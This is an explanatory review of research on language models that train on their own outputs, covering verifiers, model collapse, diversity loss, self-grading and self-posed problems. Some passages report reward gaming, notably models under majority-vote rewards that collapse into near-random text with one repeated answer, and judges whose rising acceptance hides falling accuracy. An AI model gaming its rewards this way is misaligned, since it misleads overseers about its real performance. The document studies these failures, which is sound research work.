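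Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2, but keeping the summaries to which Llama 3 gave the highest probability unexpectedly worked only about as well as choosing at random. When Llama 2 selected summaries by its own probabilities, the successor beat the generator. Feng and colleagues explain that a judge's usefulness depends on how its errors relate to the generator's, as well as on its own skill. They also think that self-selection favoured articles that were easy to learn from. Most of the articles were new to the generator, so the loop was not closed even when Llama 2 did the selecting.

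### What the model never produces

Filtering can only select from the answers a model generates. To find out how often the eigenvalue model could generate a good one, Feng and colleagues used beam search to keep 50 candidates for each matrix. For 60% of matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the truth, three times the success rate of a single answer. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate only 19% of the time. A verifier could therefore recover many good answers that the model generates but doesn't rank first. For the other 40% of matrices, it would have no good candidate to accept.

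The next table applies the verifier from the opening example to questions of different difficulty.

| Chance of a right answer at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 52% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering can make a rare success routine if the loop collects enough correct answers to hard questions and the training data doesn't fill up with answers to easy ones. It can't raise the probability of an answer that the model has no chance of generating. For other answers, the improvement depends partly on how many attempts the developer can pay for.

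Networks generalise, so a successor isn't strictly limited to what its predecessor produced. The eigenvalue models trained on verified answers were more accurate than the generator's first answers, so they must have solved some matrices that those answers got wrong. But they solved only 40% of matrices, while the generator's 50 candidates included a correct answer for 60%, so the result isn't evidence of an ability that the generator lacked altogether.

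### When the verifier is wrong

In the opening example, accuracy rises from 87% to 97% only if the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that it approves the same 8 wrong answers every time and rejects the other 32 every time, and that it is just as consistent about the right answers. The successor then produces only outputs that the verifier approves, so filtering removes nothing and accuracy stays at 87%.

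A verifier's consistent mistakes do the most damage on hard problems. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, the filtered data will contain at least ten wrong answers for every correct one.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a biased verifier in linear regression. Their verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, which may differ from the true ones. Given inputs $x$ and a generated output $y$, it accepts the pair if $y$ is close enough to its own prediction:

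$$|y - x\cdot\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The number $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The verifier only accepts or rejects each pair, and each new model learns only from the accepted pairs.

In a single round, the filter throws out extreme outputs, which reduces random error. It also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$, which adds a bias if $\theta_c$ is wrong. The model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs the bias, which is most likely when the model started with little real data and its random error was large.

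Over many rounds, filtering pulls the model toward $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Each round shrinks the gap between the model and $\theta_c$ by at least a constant factor, and the model converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the point the model converges to. An unfiltered loop lacks this pull, however much data it accumulates.

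An example with a single number shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the truth is 0, the first model's estimate is 3, the verifier's centre is −1, and each round moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to the centre. The estimate is 0.05 after six rounds and −0.95 after twenty. This is still more accurate than the first estimate, because the verifier's centre is closer to the truth than 3 is. If the centre were −5, the estimate would also pass through the truth, but it would end up near −5, farther from the truth than it started.

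Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 real images, then ran 40 rounds in which a second network, the verifier, kept the 10% of generated images that looked most realistic for each digit. When the verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. The generator's best score for distance from the real images was 21.2, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000. Much of its improvement must have come from the real images used to train the verifier. Verifiers that had seen fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest the generator got worse.

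They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with a language model of 135 million parameters, selecting generated summaries by their word overlap with human ones. The model trained on filtered summaries improved for several rounds and then stabilised, while the one trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score.

A verifier can be biased because it has access to too little data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider groups such as hospitals that cannot pool their data, so each verifier's data covers only a small and unrepresentative part of the whole. Selection then favours that part. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite a finding that acceptance scores can rise while correctness, measured from outside the loop, falls. This would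 be expected of a process that raises the acceptance rate directly and accuracy only indirectly.

Even a filter that makes no mistakes about what it checks can let other properties through. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the preference, even after the researchers filtered the data for correct format. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, as they often would in a self-improvement loop. The experiments covered a single round of training, so they don't show whether such traits build up or fade over many rounds.

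### Why selection narrows variety

Image generators such as Midjourney show the user several pictures for each prompt, and the user picks a favourite. Some favourites end up in public datasets, where developers can use them to train new models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when this cycle repeats over many generations of models.

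In their model, people see $K$ pictures and choose picture $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much they like it. The next generator learns from the chosen pictures only. If $K$ is large, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

After $t$ rounds, the loop has multiplied each picture's original probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, apart from rescaling. The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models on people's preferences. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and here that penalty shrinks as $1/t$. So users are training the model towards their preferences, even though nobody has written down a reward.

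Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The gains use up this variance and stop when none is left. In the limit, the model produces only the best-liked outputs among those the first model could produce. The proof assumes that each model reproduces its training distribution perfectly.

Even a mild preference in filtering can make one kind of output dominate. Suppose a generator starts out making two styles of picture equally often, and filtering raises the ratio of the favoured style to the other by 10% each round. After 50 rounds, the favoured style is about 117 times as common.

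The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 of them using scores from an image classifier. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator was making almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. Even when they used a seemingly neutral score, the classifier's confidence about any class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

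Mixing in real photographs largely prevented this. With two real images for every synthetic one, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Yi and colleagues instead accepted a fixed share of images for each digit, so that easy digits could not crowd out the rest. A quota protects only the categories it covers, and their verifier still rejected unusual ways of writing a digit too often. They give this as one reason why the gains stopped.

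How much the narrowing matters depends on the task. If a question has one right answer, the filter is meant to remove the wrong ones. But when there are many good answers, as with proof strategies or experimental designs, the loop may discard approaches that later, harder problems would need.

### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Most of the verifiers described so far bring in knowledge from outside the loop. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that filtering can prevent collapse without such a verifier. In their analysis, error grows exponentially over the generations unless there is enough real data. If the model instead keeps only its high-confidence outputs, the error stays within a limit even when all the training data is synthetic.

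According to Sumit and colleagues, Fu's set-up generates several candidate answers for each prompt and uses the fixed base model to give them confidence scores. The proof depends on using this model for the scores. It doesn't degrade along with the later models, so what it learned before the loop began remains available, much as retained real data does. The theorem also concerns stability, not improvement. In the eigenvalue task, choosing the candidate with the highest probability gave slightly worse answers than making a single attempt.

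Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the judge was not fixed. Each round, they kept the half of the answers that the current model was more confident about. This made the model more overconfident than training on a random half did. They ran the test only once and present it as a warning.

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does nearly the reverse, and ignores the parts of the text that are most predictable to the model. It was first released as a preprint, and Parker (September 2026) reported on it in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* as a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers noticed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. Their training rule, truncated cross-entropy, skips every token whose predicted probability is above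 a threshold, such as 0.9. More of the training signal then comes from less predictable tokens, which repeated training tends to lose.

The researchers tested the rule on small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models over six stages. At each stage, the newest model regenerated all the text from earlier stages, and they added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is harsher than the accumulate regime because the older human text isn't kept in its original form. The new rule let models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

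The method delays collapse but does not stop it, and the threshold must be chosen carefully. In a test with a repeatedly fitted bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance considerably, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. The rule also does not assess truth, since a predictable token can be right or wrong. When Sumit and colleagues used it in their five-round loop, it prevented the rise in overconfidence but did not significantly improve the model's ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

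## What happens when models train on their own work and an exact checker grades it?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often grade a model's work by fixed rules. A self-training loop with such a checker has four steps:

1. The model writes many solutions to each problem in a collection.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, runs the code on a set of tests, or, for a formal proof, checks every step.
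3. The developer trains the model to make the successful solutions more likely.
4. The updated model attempts the problems again.

The model supplies the training text, but an external checker grades it, so the loop is not closed. Selection theory predicts that the share of solutions that pass will rise. It doesn't predict how long the rise will last or whether the model will gain new abilities.

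Exact checkers differ in which errors they miss. An answer key accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and on a question with five options a blind guess passes 20% of the time. Tests miss bugs that appear only on inputs they don't include. A proof checker leaves the least room for error. Chen and colleagues rank improvement signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signal is stronger.

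### The first rounds bring most of the gain

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the loop with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed the model about ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning and used the result for the next round.

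In a loop like this, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed, as a hint, and asked for reasoning that led there. If the reasoning reached that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint.

| Test | Worked examples only | Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | Self-training | Self-training with hints |
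|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The best common-sense score nearly matched that of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. The mathematics result was much weaker. After 36 rounds, the model had produced usable reasoning for only a quarter of the training problems, and the hints barely helped.

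GPT-J did better on addition. At first it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right across sums of up to five digits. Without hints, it learned the lengths roughly in order, and did badly on each new length until it was good at the one before. Learning to solve easy problems had helped it solve harder ones. A calculation that assumes a fixed chance of success on each problem leaves out this effect.

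Sampling at a higher temperature instead of giving hints made the models worse. More varied attempts should include more right answers, but more bad reasoning reached the right answer by luck, and the steps the model learned to write out for addition degenerated into nonsense.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler loop called ReST-EM on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. The researchers gave no hints and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points in both subjects. When the researchers compared training on one model-written solution per question with training on one human solution, using the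 same 5,000 or so questions, the model's solutions worked better.

Most of the gain came in the first round. In mathematics, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. In programming, the second round made the models worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. Repeated rounds still helped somewhat in mathematics, since one round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%.

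Both projects started every round from the original pretrained model, so later rounds used new training data without inheriting any damage that earlier rounds might have done to the weights. The original model acted as an anchor, much as retained human data does in the accumulate regime. When Singh and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's model, it did about as well as the restarted model on the kind of programming problem it had trained on, but substantially worse on a different programming test.

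### A model that sets its own problems

If a fixed collection of problems causes the plateau, the loop needs new ones. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had the model write them. Each problem involves a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, some of which it hasn't seen.

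The model sets a problem of the first two kinds by writing a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the true output. The system throws out programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied only one program at the start, which returns its input unchanged.

The same model proposes and solves the problems, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing a problem depends on $s$, the share of several trial attempts that succeed:

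$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for trivial and impossible problems and 0.875 for a problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight. This favours problems that the model can solve, but only rarely.

The table gives average scores on standard programming and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
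|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 to 31.6 | 3.4 to 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The mathematics gains are striking because every training problem was about code. But a raw pretrained model often does badly on tests because nobody has trained it to answer questions. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.7 without this loop, and *Absolute Zero* training brought the raw version to 46.8. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ability the models already had.

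On tests close to the training tasks, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model had levelled off. Each step used 384 proposals and solutions, or about 77,000 over 200 steps. Rewarding good proposals had only a small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, the overall average fell by 1.4 points.

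"Zero data" describes only the self-training stage. The starting models had learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and Python supplied the right answers throughout.

### A rise and then a collapse

Longer training can undo earlier gains. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, which updates the model after every batch to make successful programs more likely. The share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200.

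Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation. In this account, early training strengthens useful habits the model already had, but further training narrows it to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured how many programs passed but not how varied they were.

This differs from the loss of tails in an imitation loop, which has no outside signal to correct errors. Lin's model trained on the same kind of problems with the same automatic grader throughout. As the calculation for filtered training showed, the average update points towards a higher pass rate, so a small and accurate enough step cannot lower the pass rate on the training problems. If training does lower it, the likely cause is steps that are too large or too noisy. The speed of the fall also fits this explanation.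 In Lin's shorter runs, about 78% of the average drop happened in a single step, whereas resampling removes rare items gradually.

The 200-step curve comes from one run with one random seed. Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step training campaigns, each starting from the previous campaign's model. In an average campaign, the pass rate peaked at 34% and ended at 17%, a much smaller fall than in the 200-step run. The next table shows several attempted remedies.

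| Method with Qwen-2.5-7B | Average pass rate after ten campaigns | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with a memory of earlier campaigns | 13.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Early stopping starts each campaign from the best version of the model in the previous one and ends it about three steps after the point where the previous one peaked. The memory method uses the record of past campaigns to decide whether to continue, shorten or reject a training strategy. It raised the final score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 4.9% to 9.5% but made no clear difference to the larger model.

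GRPO, a different update rule, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, before any rescaling. With GRPO, more of the gains carried over from one campaign to the next, but the fall within each campaign was about as large as before. One chain that combined GRPO with early stopping stayed above 30% for several campaigns, then dropped to zero in the last.

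All of these averages are below the 25% that the model scored before training, but erratic measurements weaken this evidence against long self-training. In one run, a campaign ended at 6%, and the next campaign, starting from the resulting checkpoint, began at 63%. After five ordinary campaigns, models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out problems and 41.5% on another. Part of each apparent collapse may be due to which problems were in the batch.

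Saved checkpoints limit the damage. When Lin restarted the long run from step 50, the model was at 81% after another 20 steps, but a restart from step 150 ended at zero.

### Does this training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with exact checkers mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce. Several of these researchers also worked on *Absolute Zero*.

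Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
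|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, the original 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. In a training run that they followed closely, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

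With so many attempts, the original model could raise its score through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read its reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a random program is very unlikely to pass every test. On a competition test, the original model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

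Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every number of attempts tested. This method brings in knowledge from another system and requires a stronger model, so the best model could not use it to improve itself.

Other evidence points the other way. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every $k$ they tried, although the advantage was usually largest at one attempt. Their loop ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the original model each time and limited the number of solutions per problem, all of which may have preserved variety. In Zelikman's addition experiment, learning short sums made longer ones solvable, and a model trained with hints later solved many nine- and ten-digit sums without having trained on any that long.

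The dispute was still open in mid-2026. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the original, and had called for better exploration. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, at least in its title, which claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Lin, writing the same month, still describes the early gains as sharpening existing behaviour.

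Sharpening is also hard to distinguish from a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes the proof in 36% of attempts. The model could already do every step, but in practice it can now prove something it couldn't before. A self-improving system could improve a lot through this kind of sharpening, but it would still need another source for any step that its starting model never takes.

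### Diversity collapse

Falling pass@k is one sign of diversity collapse, in which a model's answers become more alike even as its average score rises. With an exact checker, a developer can let the model make 100 attempts and use whichever one passes, but most of those attempts are wasted if the model keeps repeating the same idea. In a self-training loop, such a model also fails to produce the rare successes that the next round needs.

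Less random sampling only partly explains why the trained model's pass@k is lower than the original model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as unpredictable as the original's, measured by entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower.

A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, did poorly in both sets of experiments. With a small penalty, Yue's model had about the same single-attempt accuracy as without one but a much lower pass@128. In Lin's runs, models with a penalty still collapsed. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new campaign to the damaged model it had started from.

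Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Limiting the number of solutions per problem, as in ReST-EM, keeps easy problems from crowding out hard ones. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's prompt includes some of its past problems and an instruction to write something different. Without those examples, the average mathematics score fell by about 5 points.

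Researchers can also change what they reward. Lin describes earlier work showing that rewards for single attempts push models towards safe, similar answers, which led others to reward a group of $k$ attempts if any of them succeeds. The effect is easy to see from the slope of pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With groups of eight, the slope is about 7 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. With ordinary rewards, the slope is 1 for both. The group reward therefore shifts almost all the training pressure to problems the model still rarely solves.

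## What happens when the model grades itself?

Exact checkers need an answer key, a test suite or a formal language, and most tasks have none of these. A developer can instead have the model grade its own work. The model can score each answer, or the grade can depend on the model's confidence, which is how much probability it gave to its own words. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer counts as correct.

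Self-grading is closer to the objection's assumptions than training with an exact checker, because the model both writes the training text and judges it. But the loop is seldom completely closed, because people usually wrote the questions, and the model learned what a good answer looks like from human text before the loop began.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made self-grading widely known. One model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and training then pushed it towards its highest-scoring answer and away from its lowest-scoring one. The same weights produced the answers and the scores, so training also changed how the model scored. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, and as the origin of the typical failure of such loops.

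### Why self-grading can help

A model might be able to learn from its own grades because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. For example, finding two factors of 10,403 takes a search, while checking that 101 × 103 equals 10,403 takes one multiplication. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) builds on two accounts of how a model might use this difference.

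One is the generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues formalized in *Mind the Gap* (2025). It is the improvement in a model's output when the model selects among its own answers. For a judge that accepts or rejects, let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $v$ the chance that the judge accepts the answer, and $A$ the overall acceptance rate. One round of selection then changes accuracy by

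$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(c, v)}{A}$$

which is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Shafayat and colleagues expect self-training to keep helping for as long as the gap stays positive.

The other account is Audrey Huang and colleagues' idea of sharpening, in which training makes a model's single attempt as good as the answer it would have picked from many. Suppose the model picks by majority vote. On half of the questions, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest of its attempts over many different wrong answers. On the other half, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single attempt is right 35% of the time overall. With enough attempts, the vote is right on the first half and wrong on the second, so a model that learns to give the winning answer every time scores 50%.

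The model has improved by 15 points without any outside information. However, it used to answer each question correctly some of the time, and now it never answers half of them correctly. It can't gain anything more from these questions because every vote is now unanimous. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding agreement with the most common answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is true. The calculation treats each question separately, but a network that learns a better method on one question may do better on others, so real gains could be larger.

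Sometimes a model is no better at checking its answers than at writing them. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The amount of text that changed per round fell by 55% between the first two rounds and rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were rewording their answers without correcting them. In other runs, the models received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation, and the amount of rewriting rose by 28%.

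Chen and colleagues take that rebound as evidence that one check restores progress. This overstates the result, because the study's main measure counts edits, and a model that has found the right answer should stop editing. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show what happens over generations of models. It does suggest that small models from 2024 gained little from rereading their own work.

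### A judge with a blind spot

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain a kind of error that the judge can't detect, and 20% contain other errors. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, all of the answers with undetectable errors, and 20% of the answers with other errors. Each successor copies the accepted data exactly.

| Rounds of self-training | Right answers | Errors the judge can't see | Other errors | Share of output the judge accepts |
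|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 78% |
| 1 | 69% | 26% | 5% | 89% |
| 2 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 92% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 94% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% | 0% | 95% |
| 11 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 95% |
| 20 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 97% |

The early gain comes from removing errors the judge can detect. At the start, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After two rounds, it still accepts 90% of right answers but 97% of wrong ones, because almost all the remaining errors are ones it misses. Since it now accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, each further round of selection makes the model worse.

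The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, as in the finding Pu and colleagues cite, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

The eventual decline in accuracy depends on the judge rating the hidden errors above right answers. If it accepted every right answer, accuracy would climb to 75% and stay there, so overlooking some errors only limits the gain. Whether self-grading does lasting harm depends on how often a model rates its mistakes above its correct answers.

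### Majority voting rises, then fails

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, and an attempt earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the answer key.

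The experiments used three collections of problems for training and competition problems from outside them for testing. At its best, self-graded training on each collection roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the collections, it matched training with the answer key. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the key. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around three-quarters of the level that training with the key eventually reached, and then dropped sharply. The model also collapsed on one of the easier collections when training continued for longer.

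The majority-voting reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question, which maximized the reward because identical answers always agree. In Lin's runs with exact tests, by contrast, the reward fell when the model collapsed, because fewer programs passed.

Other models fail in similar ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports long training runs with majority-vote and confidence rewards. Only a small model specialised in mathematics stayed stable, and only with majority voting; with the confidence reward, it collapsed after about 200 steps. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed under confidence rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while collapse under majority voting did little damage outside mathematics.

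Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stopping early.** The peak came at about the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers could show when to stop. Holding back 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, before training, and those votes served as the answer key throughout. Training was much more stable and reached a similar level.
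- **Easier problems.** The researchers kept only the third of the problems on which the original model's votes agreed most. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and reached about the level of training with the answer key on all of DAPO.

Early stopping needs only a small external signal. The other two methods need none, so a loop without outside answers can at least be stable for a while. But fixed labels limit the gain, because they never become more accurate than the original model's votes.

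According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works. The paper cites studies in which models improved because of meaningless rewards or because test material had leaked into their training data. Some of the early gains credited to self-grading may therefore have little to do with the grades.

### Rewards for confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) looked at which mistakes self-grading rewards. If the model grades by majority vote and the most common answer is right, every grade is correct. If the most common answer is wrong, attempts that gave it are marked right and attempts that gave the true answer are marked wrong. On a question where 50% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, 80% of the grades are wrong. The grading errors therefore concentrate on questions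 where the model is confident and mistaken.

To test how grading errors affect training, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic, deliberately corrupting grades that were originally exact. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. When they tied the grades more closely to the model's own predictions, training reinforced the answers the model already favored, which helped where those answers were right and hurt where they were wrong.

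They then compared several sources of grades by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Source of grades | Accuracy with one attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Model acting as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Model's confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
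| Pooled votes of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Majority voting produced a little over half the gain that the answer key did, but asking the model to judge its solutions directly cut its accuracy almost in half. All the self-graded models solved fewer problems in eight attempts than the original model did, even those that had improved at single attempts. The model trained with the answer key solved slightly more. In this comparison, self-grading therefore seems to narrow a model's range of answers more than exact checking does.

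Tan and colleagues developed the best self-graded method, which uses two models trained on different parts of the question set. Each model makes eight attempts at a question, and the loop grades all 16 against their pooled answers. When one model makes a mistake with confidence, the other often gives a different answer. The method also trains on fewer of the attempts that gave the winning answer when agreement is weak. It can't catch a mistake that both models share, and models with a common origin will share many.

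### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero removes the human-written questions as well. Its designers, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each problem ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of its attempts agree with the most common answer, the Challenger earns

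$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half of the attempts agree. The system then keeps the new problems on which between three and seven of the ten attempts agreed, and trains the Solver to give the most common answer. *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, used Python to find the true answers to its self-written problems.

| Size of model | Average mathematics score before training | Best score | Score after four rounds |
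|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4, after round 1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2, after round 2 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1, after round 3 | 46.5 |

The gains are large for a system without human questions or answers. Each model's performance then declined, and the larger models peaked later. Huang and colleagues conclude that size delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, though the table covers only three small models and four rounds.

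The Solver's labels also became less reliable. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of R-Zero's majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about pictures, it fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds. This can happen even if the Solver is improving, because the Challenger's problems get harder. But it also reveals a conflict in the design, because the system selects problems on which the Solver is unsure, where its majority votes are least reliable.

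Label accuracy doesn't have to fall. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), it rose steadily over three rounds as a model labelled a pool of problems and trained on its highest-confidence labels. That system had no Challenger making the problems harder as the model improved.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. The model's score again peaked in round three but ended 11.57 points below its score before training. To find out why, they had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, inspect 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. In round one, 76.5% of the questions were valid. By round five, only 39.5% were, and the rest had missing conditions, contradictions or undefined terms. R-Zero's filter made the problem worse, because broken questions tend to produce the mixed answers that the filter selects.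 Fewer than 28% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid.

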